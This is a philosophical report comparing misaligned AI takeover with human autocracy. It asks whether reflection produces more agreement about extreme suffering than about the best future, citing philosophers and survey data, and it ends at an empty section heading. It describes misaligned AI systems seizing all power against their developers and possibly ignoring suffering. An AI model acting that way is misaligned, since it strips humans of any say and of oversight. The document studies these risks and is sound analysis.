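# Agreement about suffering and agreement about the good in comparing AI takeover with human autocracy

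## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced AI could put control of the whole world into very few hands. People who worry about this usually have two outcomes in mind. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, against the intentions of their developers and every other human group. An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers meant it to have. In a human autocracy, one person or a small group gains effectively all power, with AI systems that obey them. In both cases, everyone else loses any say in what happens next, possibly permanently. The question of which would be worse is partly practical, because some precautions reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, an AI system that always obeys its owner is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is more useful to an owner who wants to seize power.

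People comparing AI takeover with human autocracy usually ask how much of the future's positive value each ruler would waste. That value could be enormous, whether it lies in happy lives, knowledge or something else. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, mainly asks how well each would use the future, and raises sadism and revenge as a further point. A ruler with near-unlimited technology gets roughly what it wants, so how much value is lost depends heavily on whether the ruler would, after enough thought, come to want what other people want.

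One can also ask how much extreme suffering each ruler would cause or allow, and the answer may be different. Both questions come up in the comments on the copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* posted to the forum LessWrong, where two commenters made claims that could both be true. One recalled that several people had already considered the matter and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The other pointed out that, depending on your values, extinction by AI can be preferable to a human ruler willing to impose severe suffering on you.

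### Value lost

The usual scale comes from *No Easy Eutopia*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go well or badly. Extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity scores 0. A best feasible future, which must be at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, scores 1. Scores in between are defined using gambles. For example, a future scores 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction. Any future above 0.5 counts as mostly great. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) scores both misaligned AI takeover and extinction at roughly 0, and expects futures that avoid both to be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible ones.

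Value lost is the share of the best achievable positive value that a future fails to realise. That figure is not enough on its own because it leaves out suffering. Suppose the best achievable future would fill a thousand star systems with flourishing lives, each system worth the same. One ruler keeps a single system flourishing and leaves the other 999 empty. Another also keeps one system flourishing, but leaves 998 empty and fills the last with minds in agony. Each realises one thousandth of the achievable positive value, so value lost is 99.9 per cent in both cases, although only the second future contains vast suffering.

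The obvious fix is to subtract the suffering, which Forethought's scale allows because scores can go below zero. But the score then depends on the weight given to suffering, meaning how many units of positive value it takes to offset one unit of suffering. If the agonised system holds as many units of suffering as a flourishing one holds of good, the crueller ruler's future scores zero at a weight of 1, the same as extinction, and minus nine thousandths at a weight of 10. Very different futures can also get the same net score. At a weight of 10, a ruler with eleven flourishing systems and one agonised system scores the same as the ruler who built one flourishing system and hurt nobody. It is safer to score the good and the suffering separately, at least until there is some reason to combine them.

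A future can also lose most of its potential value and still be lovely. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, happy and free, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, this society achieves almost none of the value possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and even an ideal civilisation across the whole Milky Way would capture only one part in 20 billion. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that such fractions make a future sound barren when it may be far better than the present.

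### Suffering risks

The standard term for the other account, suffering risk or s-risk, comes from *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017). The paper defines an s-risk as one whose bad outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. It contrasts this with what earlier writers called value extinction, where some form of humanity may survive but an AI runs the future on values that every present-day human would find worthless. A future after value extinction has zero value, whereas an s-risk can make the future's value negative, though it need not.

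Whether it does depends on which kind of outcome the risk leads to, and Sotala and Gloor name three:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at some time endures hellish suffering, and the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, at some time more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
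- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when one adds up everyone who will ever live.

In the first kind of outcome, the fraction of minds that suffer can be tiny. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those were in torment, that would be ten trillion minds around one star, about a hundred times the number of humans ever born. The other two definitions count minds and ignore the intensity of their suffering, which is a limitation. If the flourishing and agonised systems in the example of the crueller ruler above had equal populations, that future would be an astronomical suffering outcome but not a net suffering one, because the minds in agony wouldn't outnumber the flourishing ones.

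### Rulers and reflection

The definition of AI takeover given above follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which also excludes cases where AI systems acquire power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* defines takeover more loosely, as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. The stricter definition is more useful here because it depends on whom the AI systems obey. If a general orders an army of AI systems to conquer the planet and they do it, AI systems have seized power and nearly all humans have lost theirs, but the general's values will shape what follows, so this is human autocracy. Neither kind of takeover has to kill everyone.

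*AI-enabled coups* presents the two dangers as closely related, with similar threat models. It deals mostly with seizures of a single country but adds that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world. The relevant comparison is at world scale, since a national dictator still has rivals. The distinction between human and AI rule can also be unclear. As another commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* noted, a human who took over the world would observe, decide and act largely through AI, while an AI that did so would be a product of human design and training.

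Reflection means thinking through one's values with better information, more time and fewer errors of reasoning. Reflective convergence occurs when agents who start with different values reach the same ones through reflection. Reflection does not guarantee convergence. A person is in *reflective equilibrium* when they have adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* models a community whose members are all guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium, and finds it surprisingly hard for them to settle on a small number of shared equilibria.

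Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses a demanding form of convergence, in which most people with power come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and are motivated by it. If reflection under decent conditions normally led to this, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed. Convergence in belief alone would not be enough, because a ruler could sincerely conclude that something is terrible and still not care.

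Forethought describes three possibilities: almost no beings with different preferences would converge; humans would converge with each other, but AI systems and aliens would end up with different views; or a fairly high fraction of all of them would converge. Forethought doubts the second, though many people assume it. All three treat the good as a single package, but humans and AI systems could agree widely about what is terrible and hardly at all about what is best. This report uses "asymmetric convergence" for the claim that reflective convergence is stronger about what is bad than about what is best.

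### Four asymmetries

Asymmetric convergence is easy to confuse with other claims about good and bad that sound like it. The four are:

1. *Agreement.* After reflection, people (and perhaps AI systems) agree more about what is bad than about what is best.
2. *Weight.* A bad counts for more than a good of the same size.
3. *Cost.* Bads take fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them.
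4. *Width.* The best futures are a narrow target, and merely acceptable ones are a broad target.

The comparison of rulers starts from agreement. The other three claims have their own literature and their own uses.

Weight concerns how to evaluate a future that contains suffering. MacAskill, in a footnote that cites draft work, estimates that under moral uncertainty bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. Other views reach a similar conclusion without a multiplier. If the total good has an upper limit, the total bad has no comparable limit, and the two are totalled separately, then a large enough civilisation can add no more good while the bad keeps growing. An observer can use both ideas to judge what a ruler did, but not to predict what the ruler will do. Agreement does help predict that if it comes with motivation.

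Forethought distinguishes how much goods and bads weigh against each other from how many resources they take to create. It notes that some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would compensate for them. This would be a fact about physics and minds, and it could hold even if everyone gave goods and bads equal weight. A small amount of resources devoted to cruelty could then cancel out the good done with a much larger amount.

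Forethought illustrates width with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, taken as the best feasible one, scores about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. So three futures in four get no more than about 7 per cent of the way to the best feasible one, and a single bad factor is enough to put a future among them. Avoiding horror is a broader target than reaching the ideal because many more plans would achieve it, but that breadth is not evidence that people agree about what is bad. Two rulers with nothing in common could both produce futures free of torture simply because neither had any use for it.

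Agreement can hold when the other three fail. Suppose everyone, after reflection, thinks that agony is bad and that an hour of it is exactly as bad as an hour of bliss is good, and suppose the two take the same resources to produce. Half of these people would count any peaceful future full of worship as near-best, the other half any peaceful future without it, and countless futures would satisfy either half. Nobody's ideal is hard to satisfy, and suffering neither counts for more than happiness nor takes fewer resources to produce. The two halves still agree about which futures are worst, but they disagree about which are best. The reverse is also possible. People could hold that undeserved suffering weighs ten times as much as happiness, have technology that makes suffering easy to produce, and have very exacting ideals, yet disagree bitterly about whether the suffering of the wicked is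 bad.

### Three strengths of agreement

"Everyone agrees that extreme suffering is bad" can mean several things, and some of them would restrain a ruler much more than others.

Agreement on badness, the weakest kind, is agreement that extreme suffering counts against an outcome. In what is probably the easiest case, MacAskill says that even people who deny that outcomes settle what is right will want to make sense of the claim that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. A ruler can accept that extreme suffering is bad and still torture people for the sake of something the ruler cares about more.

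Agreement on cheap prevention is the stronger agreement that extreme suffering should be prevented when that costs little. Suppose a ruler's factories run on digital minds that suffer as they work, and a redesign would end the suffering but reduce output by a millionth. A ruler who shares this agreement would order the redesign. In a world with many powers, it might happen even if most people didn't care because, as Forethought notes, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better when the cost is low. Under either kind of takeover, that minority would have little or nothing to pay with, so the redesign would depend on the ruler's own values.

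The strongest form of agreement is agreement on priority, which means agreeing that preventing extreme suffering comes before creating positive goods. Suppose a ruler can fill a galaxy with 10^20 happy lives, but only by a method that leaves a billion people in lifelong torment. Sotala and Gloor point out that classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, may well accept this trade, while people who hold that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture will refuse it. Both groups still agree that the torment is bad, and both would give up something small to avoid it.

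Sotala and Gloor expect the same pattern. They think it relatively uncontroversial that anyone whose values treat suffering as bad has some reason to want s-risks averted, but they expect value systems to differ once preventing s-risks means accepting a higher risk of extinction. The first claim covers only value systems that give suffering some weight, and a misaligned AI might give it none.

"Costs little" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to resources such as energy and output or to whatever the ruler wants. The ruler's choices depend on the second, which for the factory owner is the same as the first. The two differ under sadism, an intrinsic preference that others suffer, whether for pleasure or because they are thought to deserve it. Sparing a prisoner may use none of a sadist's resources and still deprive him of what he wanted.

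## Why reflection might agree more about the bad than about the best

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart wrote that "people more readily agree on evils than on goods". His brother J. J. C. Smart later illustrated this with the early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a simple game, but would both choose an occasional visit to the dentist over chronic toothache. Woodard quotes both brothers in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* and points out that neither cites any evidence.

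Surveys can show what people think today, but a ruler with advanced AI could reflect for far longer than anyone has so far, which might end existing agreement or create new agreement. There are four main arguments for expecting reflection to produce more agreement about the worst futures than about the best ones, though they don't all support the same degree of agreement.

### What pain is like

The most direct argument starts from the experience of pain. Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, considers someone in pain who steps back and looks at it from no particular person's point of view. The sufferer already wants the pain to stop. This desire is involuntary and doesn't depend on any other desire, and according to Nagel it isn't about whose pain it is. So the sufferer can keep it when taking the wider view, where it becomes the judgement that "This experience ought not to go on, whoever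 is having it." If Nagel is right, anyone who has been in pain and thinks about it clearly should conclude that pain counts against an outcome, whatever else they care about.

Nagel treats physical pleasure the same way, so this alone doesn't make agreement about the bad stronger than agreement about the good. The difference comes from the other things people want. In his earlier lecture *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1980) held that pain is bad from everyone's point of view, while other values depend on a particular person's projects. If you have spent years trying to climb a certain mountain, you have a reason to reach the top that a stranger doesn't share. Futures full of extreme suffering are bad mainly because of how the suffering feels. Pleasure is only part of most people's ideal future, which is also full of projects, relationships and ways of life. People who reflected as Nagel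 describes could therefore largely agree about the worst futures but disagree widely about the best.

Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the Quantum Leap to Agent-Neutral Value*, thinks Nagel hasn't shown that a person's pain is bad for anybody else, even if everyone's pain is equally awful for the person who has it. A ruler could grant that your pain is as awful for you as his is for him and still see no reason to do anything about yours.

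Janaway's *Attitudes to Suffering* explains that Derek Parfit thought people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. These beliefs included what he called the "double badness of suffering", which means that all suffering is bad for the sufferer and also impersonally bad, in that it makes things worse from a point of view that is nobody's in particular. He thought people already agreed enough that suffering is bad for the sufferer. He accepted that some didn't think all suffering impersonally bad, because they believed wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but he hoped they would change their minds. Parfit himself held that "no one could ever deserve to suffer", as quoted in The New York Review of Books.

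The disagreement that Parfit left open matters here because agreement on badness requires suffering to count against the outcome. A retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, agrees that punishment is bad for the wrongdoer but denies that it makes the outcome worse. What Parfit considered settled therefore falls short of agreement on badness. It also isn't clearly an asymmetry between suffering and happiness, since *On What Matters* (Parfit 2011) also says that on all plausible theories a person's well-being consists partly in being happy. People may agree that happiness is part of a good life, just as they agree about suffering, and still disagree about what else a good life includes.

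Parfit thought he couldn't ignore Friedrich Nietzsche, who often wrote as if suffering were something to welcome, but he argued that this wasn't Nietzsche's real view. Janaway disagrees. On his reading, Nietzsche thought that people grow by living through suffering and making sense of it, and so have reason to want some of it. Janaway compares this with Kay Redfield Jamison, a professor of psychiatry, who wrote that she thought she would choose to have her bipolar disorder because it had made her feel more things, and feel them more deeply. This is a real disagreement about suffering in general, but it has little bearing on extreme suffering. Janaway's Nietzsche thinks we have reason not to want suffering that stays brute and meaningless, and he needn't think that being touched by a red-hot iron makes anyone's life go better. Nor could a mind in permanent agony grow from its suffering, because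 it would have no later life in which to do so.

A harder case is someone who knows exactly how bad pain feels and wants other people to feel it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, who above all wants others to suffer. He has his facts right, he reasons without error, and his aims are consistent, so more reflection wouldn't change his values. Knowing how pain feels wouldn't change them either, because he needs that knowledge to make others suffer.

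The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he would have reason to torture people. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) summarises her theory as the view that you have a moral reason to do something if doing it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about what to do and value. Caligula's other judgements all favour cruelty, so torture passes this test. Saying that he has good reason to be cruel sounds wrong, but according to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's answer is to set aside intuitions about words.

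Street's 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, defends coherent eccentrics more generally. Its title refers to a character Parfit invented, who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version whose preferences change at midnight, so he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he scheduled for that day. He may have been through this many times, yet he keeps scheduling agony for a future self he doesn't currently care about. If knowing what agony is like needn't make you care about your own agony next Tuesday, it needn't make you care about the agony of strangers.

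Greif's (2025) *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* raises five objections to Street's theory. But for predicting what a ruler would do, it hardly matters whether Caligula has a reason to torture people or is making a moral mistake he would never notice, and his victims are equally badly off either way. A better reply is that Caligula is possible but not necessarily likely. Cruel people usually also have friends, principles and a self-image that doesn't fit their cruelty, so reflection could lead them to notice a conflict. Even a dictator who enjoys cruelty now might not endorse it after reflecting. Gibbard's example shows that reflection doesn't guarantee agreement about what is bad, but it leaves open how common the exceptions would be.

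AI systems raise a different problem, because they may never have felt pain. Forethought discusses a view called meta-ethical hedonism, on which goodness and badness are properties of experience that we have direct access to. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without thinking that you are in pain. On this view, feeling something bad would similarly incline you to believe that it is bad. Humans, aliens and AI systems that had the same experiences would then tend towards the same conclusions. Forethought sees some merit in this argument but warns against being confident in it. The argument would also apply only to beings that have these experiences, and an AI system could know every published fact about pain without ever having felt it.

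So the experience of pain gives us reason to expect beings who can suffer to agree that suffering is bad, except those who want their victims to suffer or think the victims deserve it, but not to expect agreement about how much to give up to prevent suffering.

### Fewer questions to disagree about

A LessWrong post, *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, suggests why reflection might lead to more agreement about the bad than about the best, even if the ruler feels nothing. Some people think the most valuable things are complicated mixtures of meaning, friendship, love, beauty and other goods. Extreme pain, by contrast, seems simple. The post mainly uses this contrast to argue that agony probably takes less energy to produce than the best goods do, but a footnote adds that people disagree more about what is most valuable than about what is bad. Some think only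 happiness matters and others add justice or diversity, but nearly everyone thinks suffering is bad.

Complexity could explain the disagreement, though the footnote doesn't make this connection. Suppose that describing an ideal future means answering ten independent questions, each with two defensible answers. Two people who choose their answers at random then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of describing the same ideal. If describing the worst future means answering only two such questions, their chance of matching is 1 in 4.

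Forethought calls these open questions "free parameters" and argues that reflection won't settle them if there are no moral facts to guide it. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Many of the candidates would be experiences nobody has ever had. People who aren't utilitarians face more questions, such as which goods matter besides welfare and whether each extra unit of a good adds as much value as the last.

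Bads, like goods, can be specified in many ways. Anyone who wanted to create the worst possible future would have to decide which minds suffer most for a given amount of energy and which kind of agony is worst, and two sadists could disagree about this as much as two utilitarians disagree about bliss. But people who want to prevent suffering can leave most of these questions open. Two people who disagree about whether burning is worse than suffocating can still agree to prevent both.

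The same is true of much of the philosophy of pain. *Pain's Evils* describes a dispute over whether pain is bad because we dislike the sensation or because the sensation is unpleasant. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, holds that pain is bad unless the person likes or values it. These views explain pain's badness differently and sometimes disagree about mild cases, but all of them can condemn agony that its victim hates. Disagreements about the ideal can't be set aside in the same way, because a ruler who wants the best future has to pick one ideal.

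Forethought considers a related objection, that everyone could converge on seeking the experiences minds find most attractive and avoiding those they find most aversive. It answers that many people value experiences that are aversive in other contexts or to other people, such as intense exercise and sad films. This is evidence against convergence on which experiences are best, but weaker evidence against convergence on which are terrible. Exercise and sad films are mild compared with torture, and people choose them and can stop when they want.

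Some of the remaining questions are too important to leave open, though, such as which beings can suffer. Imagine a future in which ten billion people live happily, served by a quadrillion digital workers that behave as if they were in distress. Someone who thinks the workers feel nothing may consider this future close to ideal. Someone who thinks they feel what they appear to feel will consider it terrible, with a hundred thousand victims for every happy person. The two can disagree this much even if they agree completely about how bad agony is. Forethought adds that people could design digital minds never to complain, which would remove even the outward signs of distress.

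People already disagree in practice about animals. Forethought reports that humans were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. It says this looks like a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, and that giving up chicken would be a small sacrifice for people in rich countries. Most of those people would presumably say that suffering is bad. Either they doubt that chickens suffer much, or they don't think it matters much when chickens do, or they haven't thought about it. Reflection might change that, but people can agree that suffering is bad without agreeing to prevent it, even when that would take little sacrifice.

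What people deserve is another open question, as the retributivist showed. How to weigh suffering against happiness is also open, and it already divides classical utilitarians from people who think nothing can outweigh torture.

These disputes seem to leave some cases settled. Hardly anyone needs to answer a difficult question to condemn the pointless torture of innocent human beings. But such cases might cover only a small part of what a ruler could do. If most future minds are digital, most decisions about suffering will concern beings whose capacity to suffer is in dispute.

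Even the core might change under very long reflection. Forethought compares reflection to a partly random walk through possible views. In its simplest model, the expected distance between two people who start with the same views grows with the square root of time, so if they reflect a hundred times as long, they end up ten times as far apart. They also have to choose how to reflect, such as how much weight to give their first intuitions compared with simplicity and how far they are willing to move from their starting point. Someone who values simplicity enough might discard an intuition against torture to keep a theory simple.

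If people are to keep agreeing about suffering while their views about the ideal diverge, there must be a reason. Simplicity alone can't be the reason, because on some simple views suffering doesn't matter at all. The obvious candidate is what pain feels like, so this argument depends partly on the argument from acquaintance. It does explain why people who already care about suffering would agree not only that it is bad but also that it should be prevented when that requires little sacrifice, provided the victims clearly can suffer and don't seem to deserve it. They have no reason to agree on how much priority to give suffering, because how to weigh it against other things is one of the questions still open.

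### Political theories built on shared evils

Several political thinkers have treated agreement about evils as a starting point. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper told reformers to fight the worst existing evils instead of pursuing an ideal society. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and Happiness*, quotes Popper's claim that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well.

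Judith Shklar's essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) treats cruelty, and the fear of it, as the greatest evil in politics. Shklar offered no highest good for everyone to aim at. She wanted institutions that restrain the people with the power to be cruel. Bernard Gert's account of what he called common morality starts from a short list of harms that every rational person wants to avoid unless they have an adequate reason to accept them: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Gert allowed that rational people rank these harms differently.

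In Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), three children each claim a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. People with different theories of justice would give it to different children, and Sen doubts that any amount of impartial reasoning would produce a single answer. He thinks the same people can still agree, often for different reasons, that some existing injustices are intolerable, and can act on that agreement without first describing a perfectly just society.

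In these theories, people could agree simply because each fears becoming a victim, even if they don't care about suffering for its own sake. This is a serious problem for predicting what a ruler would do. Gert's rational people want to avoid harm to themselves and those they care about, and they have reason to support common rules because they are vulnerable. But Gert didn't think harming others was always irrational, and a ruler with effectively all power and no rivals isn't vulnerable in the same way. Shklar's citizens fear cruelty from the powerful, but such a ruler has nobody more powerful to fear.

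People also have other practical reasons to agree at present. Forethought points out that expressing unusual moral views can bring disapproval and make it harder to trade or cooperate. Over time, such pressure can change what people believe. In the 19th century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that prohibited plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement produced by pressure might disappear once the pressure is removed, and a sole ruler would face very little pressure.

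Some people would clearly object to cruelty out of care rather than fear, even if they knew they would never be its victims. They campaign against the mistreatment of animals and of prisoners in distant countries, and they are horrified by atrocities that ended centuries ago. Shklar ranked cruelty as the worst of the vices, not merely a danger to those living near it. And if people object to the same evil for several independent reasons, as Sen expects, they may still object after losing one of them. These points suggest that some of today's agreement would survive total security, but the theories don't show how much. They were written for people who have to live alongside one another, so the question didn't need an answer.

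Torture is a useful example because governments have gone beyond calling it bad. In *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of a book with the same title, Fried notes that the United Nations Convention against Torture allows "No exceptional circumstances whatsoever" to justify it. On paper, this gives the prohibition priority over whatever a government might gain by breaking it. But Allhoff, in *A Defense of Torture*, argues that torture is sometimes morally required. He and a supporter of the absolute ban can agree that torture is terrible, and presumably on preventing it when little would be lost by doing so, but they disagree about whether anything could be important enough to justify it.

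Popper gave suffering more priority than the other three did. He wrote that, from the moral point of view, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Vinding also quotes, supports a more moderate view with a thought experiment in which a new drug gives people joy exactly as intense as the agony that anaesthesia prevents during surgery. Mayerfeld thinks it is clear that providing this drug would be less important than providing anaesthesia, and many people will probably agree.

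But taking the priority of suffering to its limit leads to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. R. N. Smart objected to Popper that someone who cared only about minimising suffering would have to favour painlessly destroying all life. Woodard calls that version of the view extremely implausible, though he adds that Smart may have misattributed it to Popper, who said only that promoting happiness is much less urgent than helping those who suffer. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to more moderate versions. Suppose you stay to the end of a film while very hungry, and your enjoyment outweighs your discomfort, so you are better off overall. If suffering counts for sufficiently more than happiness, your choice makes the world morally worse even though it is better for you and affects nobody else, which Ord finds absurd. Defenders of priority can reply that hunger in a cinema isn't extreme suffering,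 but they then have to say where priority begins, and people would disagree about that.

Philosophers who have thought hard about whether preventing suffering takes priority over promoting the good remain divided. This is some evidence that reflection would not produce agreement on the question, although they have had far less time than a future ruler might. The political theories give stronger support for agreement on preventing suffering when this takes few resources, at least among people who depend on one another. If a ruler depends on nobody, the theories give reason to expect agreement only to the extent that the ruler cares about the victims.

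### Ruling out and choosing

People can agree to rule out a terrible future as long as each of them ranks it somewhere near the bottom, even if their reasons are entirely different. Choosing the best future together requires more agreement, because they have to agree about the top of their rankings.

Suppose three people score the same four futures. The hedonist values pleasure, the perfectionist values excellence and achievement, and the third person values satisfied preferences. Each gives 100 to their favourite future and 0 to any future that is no better or worse than an empty one. The scores are invented.

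| Future | Hedonist | Perfectionist | Preference view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bliss | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Achievement | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Satisfied preferences | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Mass torture | −100 | −60 | −90 |

The four futures form six pairs. In the three pairs that include mass torture, everyone prefers the other future. At least one person dissents on each of the remaining pairs. For instance, the hedonist prefers bliss to achievement, while the others prefer achievement.

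Their agreement does very little to reduce the value lost. Each person's favourite future scores at most 10 for the other two. If any of the three became sole ruler and created their favourite, the other two would each think that at least 90 per cent of the achievable value had been lost, though neither would think the result was horrific.

Ruling out bad futures would keep some of its advantage even if people didn't agree on which futures are bad. Suppose three people each consider one future in a thousand mostly great and one in ten horrific, and that their opinions are statistically independent. The chance that all three consider a randomly chosen future mostly great is one in a billion. The chance that none of them considers it horrific is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so they could easily find a future that horrifies none of them. This asymmetry of width helps people who have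 to bargain, but a sole ruler doesn't need to find a future that everyone else accepts.

The example therefore depends on the bottom row of the table, where all three scores are negative. A perfectionist who cared only about achievement would give mass torture a 0, because it contains no achievement. To give it −60, the perfectionist must also believe that something in the torture is bad in itself, such as the agony or the ruin of people's abilities. Woodard makes a similar point, crediting the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that a theory of what makes a life go well often doesn't explain what makes it go badly. The scores rest on the assumption that all three people have a theory of the bad as well as a theory of the good, and that extreme suffering features in each theory of the bad. That is plausible for humans, who know what pain is like. But an AI system whose goals had nothing to do with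 suffering might score every future by how well it served those goals, and give torture no special weight.

A different problem arises if we add a fourth person, a retributivist who scores a future in which the guilty are in torment at +20, while the other three score it as they scored mass torture. The four no longer agree that this future is worse than an empty one, or even that the suffering in it is bad, because the retributivist counts the suffering of the guilty in its favour. They might also disagree about preventing that suffering even if sparing the guilty used no resources, because it would lower the retributivist's score by 20 points.

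If the four people shared power, the retributivist would have little influence, because the average score for torturing the guilty would be −57.5 and the other three would vote against it. If the retributivist ruled alone, only their score of +20 would matter. Whether the torture happened would then depend on the alternatives, because the retributivist might prefer another future or find a way to have both.

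A defender of the argument can reply that this retributivist is unusual. Most people who believe in desert also think punishment should be proportionate, and few crimes, if any, could make endless agony proportionate. The defender can also make the narrower claim that everyone would still rule out torturing the innocent. Both points are reasonable, and they leave people agreeing that the suffering of victims whom everyone considers innocent is bad and worth preventing when that takes little sacrifice.

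However, the narrower claim gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the retributivist scores the torture of the innocent at −80 and the torture of the guilty at +20, and scores a mixed group in proportion. A future in which 70 per cent of the victims are guilty then gets −10, one in which 80 per cent are guilty gets zero, and one in which 90 per cent are guilty gets +10. A retributivist ruler could sincerely condemn the torture of innocent people and still approve of a future in which almost a fifth of the victims were innocent. The true share could be much higher if the ruler had mistaken or very broad ideas about guilt, and counted heretics or former opponents as guilty.

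## What surveys of people and tests of AI models show

If asymmetric convergence is true, people's answers to questions about suffering should be closer together than their answers about the ideal, at least after they have thought hard. Psychologists have mostly asked how much happiness it takes to make up for some suffering and reported the average answer. That average measures how much weight people give suffering, but whether they agree depends on the spread of answers. An average of three to one could mean that everyone said three, or that half said one and half said five.

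### How much happiness makes up for suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One experiment used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). Participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some in extreme bliss and the rest in extreme suffering, and said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The mean answer among 91 people was 72.03 per cent.

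The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was almost 20 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation below the mean would accept a world with 52 per cent in bliss, or about 1.1 blissful people for each one in agony, while someone one standard deviation above it would want 92 per cent, or 11.5 for each one in agony. Two fairly ordinary respondents could therefore differ by a factor of ten, which is far from agreement on how much priority suffering should have.

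It is also doubtful that the answers are exchange rates. Other groups in the same experiment judged milder experiences. When the happy people were only at +1 and the unhappy ones at −100, weighting each point on the scale equally would require 99 per cent of the population to be happy, but participants asked for 82 per cent on average. When the happy people were in extreme bliss and the others were very mildly unhappy, equal weighting would require only 1 per cent to be in bliss, but participants wanted 62 per cent. They evidently weren't multiplying intensity by the number of people, so the 72 per cent figure doesn't show how they would trade agony against bliss on a large scale.

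People may also want extra happiness because they picture suffering as more intense. Another experiment, with 278 participants, addressed this by specifying mild experiences of exactly equal intensity. On average, participants then required about 61 per cent of people to be happy, or roughly one and a half happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and the 37 per cent of participants who answered 50 or 51 gave suffering no extra weight.

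Wording also makes a big difference. Althaus has described a pilot in which 101 people considered pushing a button on a machine that would create one new adult. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), they rated pushing it at 4.4 if the person would be happy and 1.4 if the person would be miserable. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy organisation, cites a similar question from Caviola's team. On average, people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. All 14 participants in an older pilot refused to give one person a minute of intense pain so that someone else could have ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure.

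People seem much more reluctant to cause suffering than to call a world that contains it good overall. The button questions may be closer to a ruler's situation, since a ruler decides what to create.

The blog Slate Star Codex surveyed its readers about the trade-off in terms of heaven and hell. A LessWrong commenter who went through the results counted about 10 per cent who preferred a less than even chance of heaven, with hell otherwise, to certain oblivion. That suggests few readers thought the goodness of heaven outweighs the badness of hell. But about 6 per cent said they would rather have hell for certain than not exist. Anyone who means that should accept any gamble between heaven and hell, so these readers could make up more than half of the 10 per cent. Some may value existence however bad it is, and others may have been joking or careless. The blog's readers also aren't representative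 of humanity.

In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) come closest to finding consensus on giving priority to the worst-off. They asked 115 UK adults to divide resources between two groups, which determined how healthy each group would be and whether it would exist. They estimate that 98.7 per cent were averse to inequality and would sacrifice some total health to help the worst-off. But that figure includes people with only a slight aversion, and the experiment concerned ill health, which is usually far from extreme suffering.

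### Where people agree more

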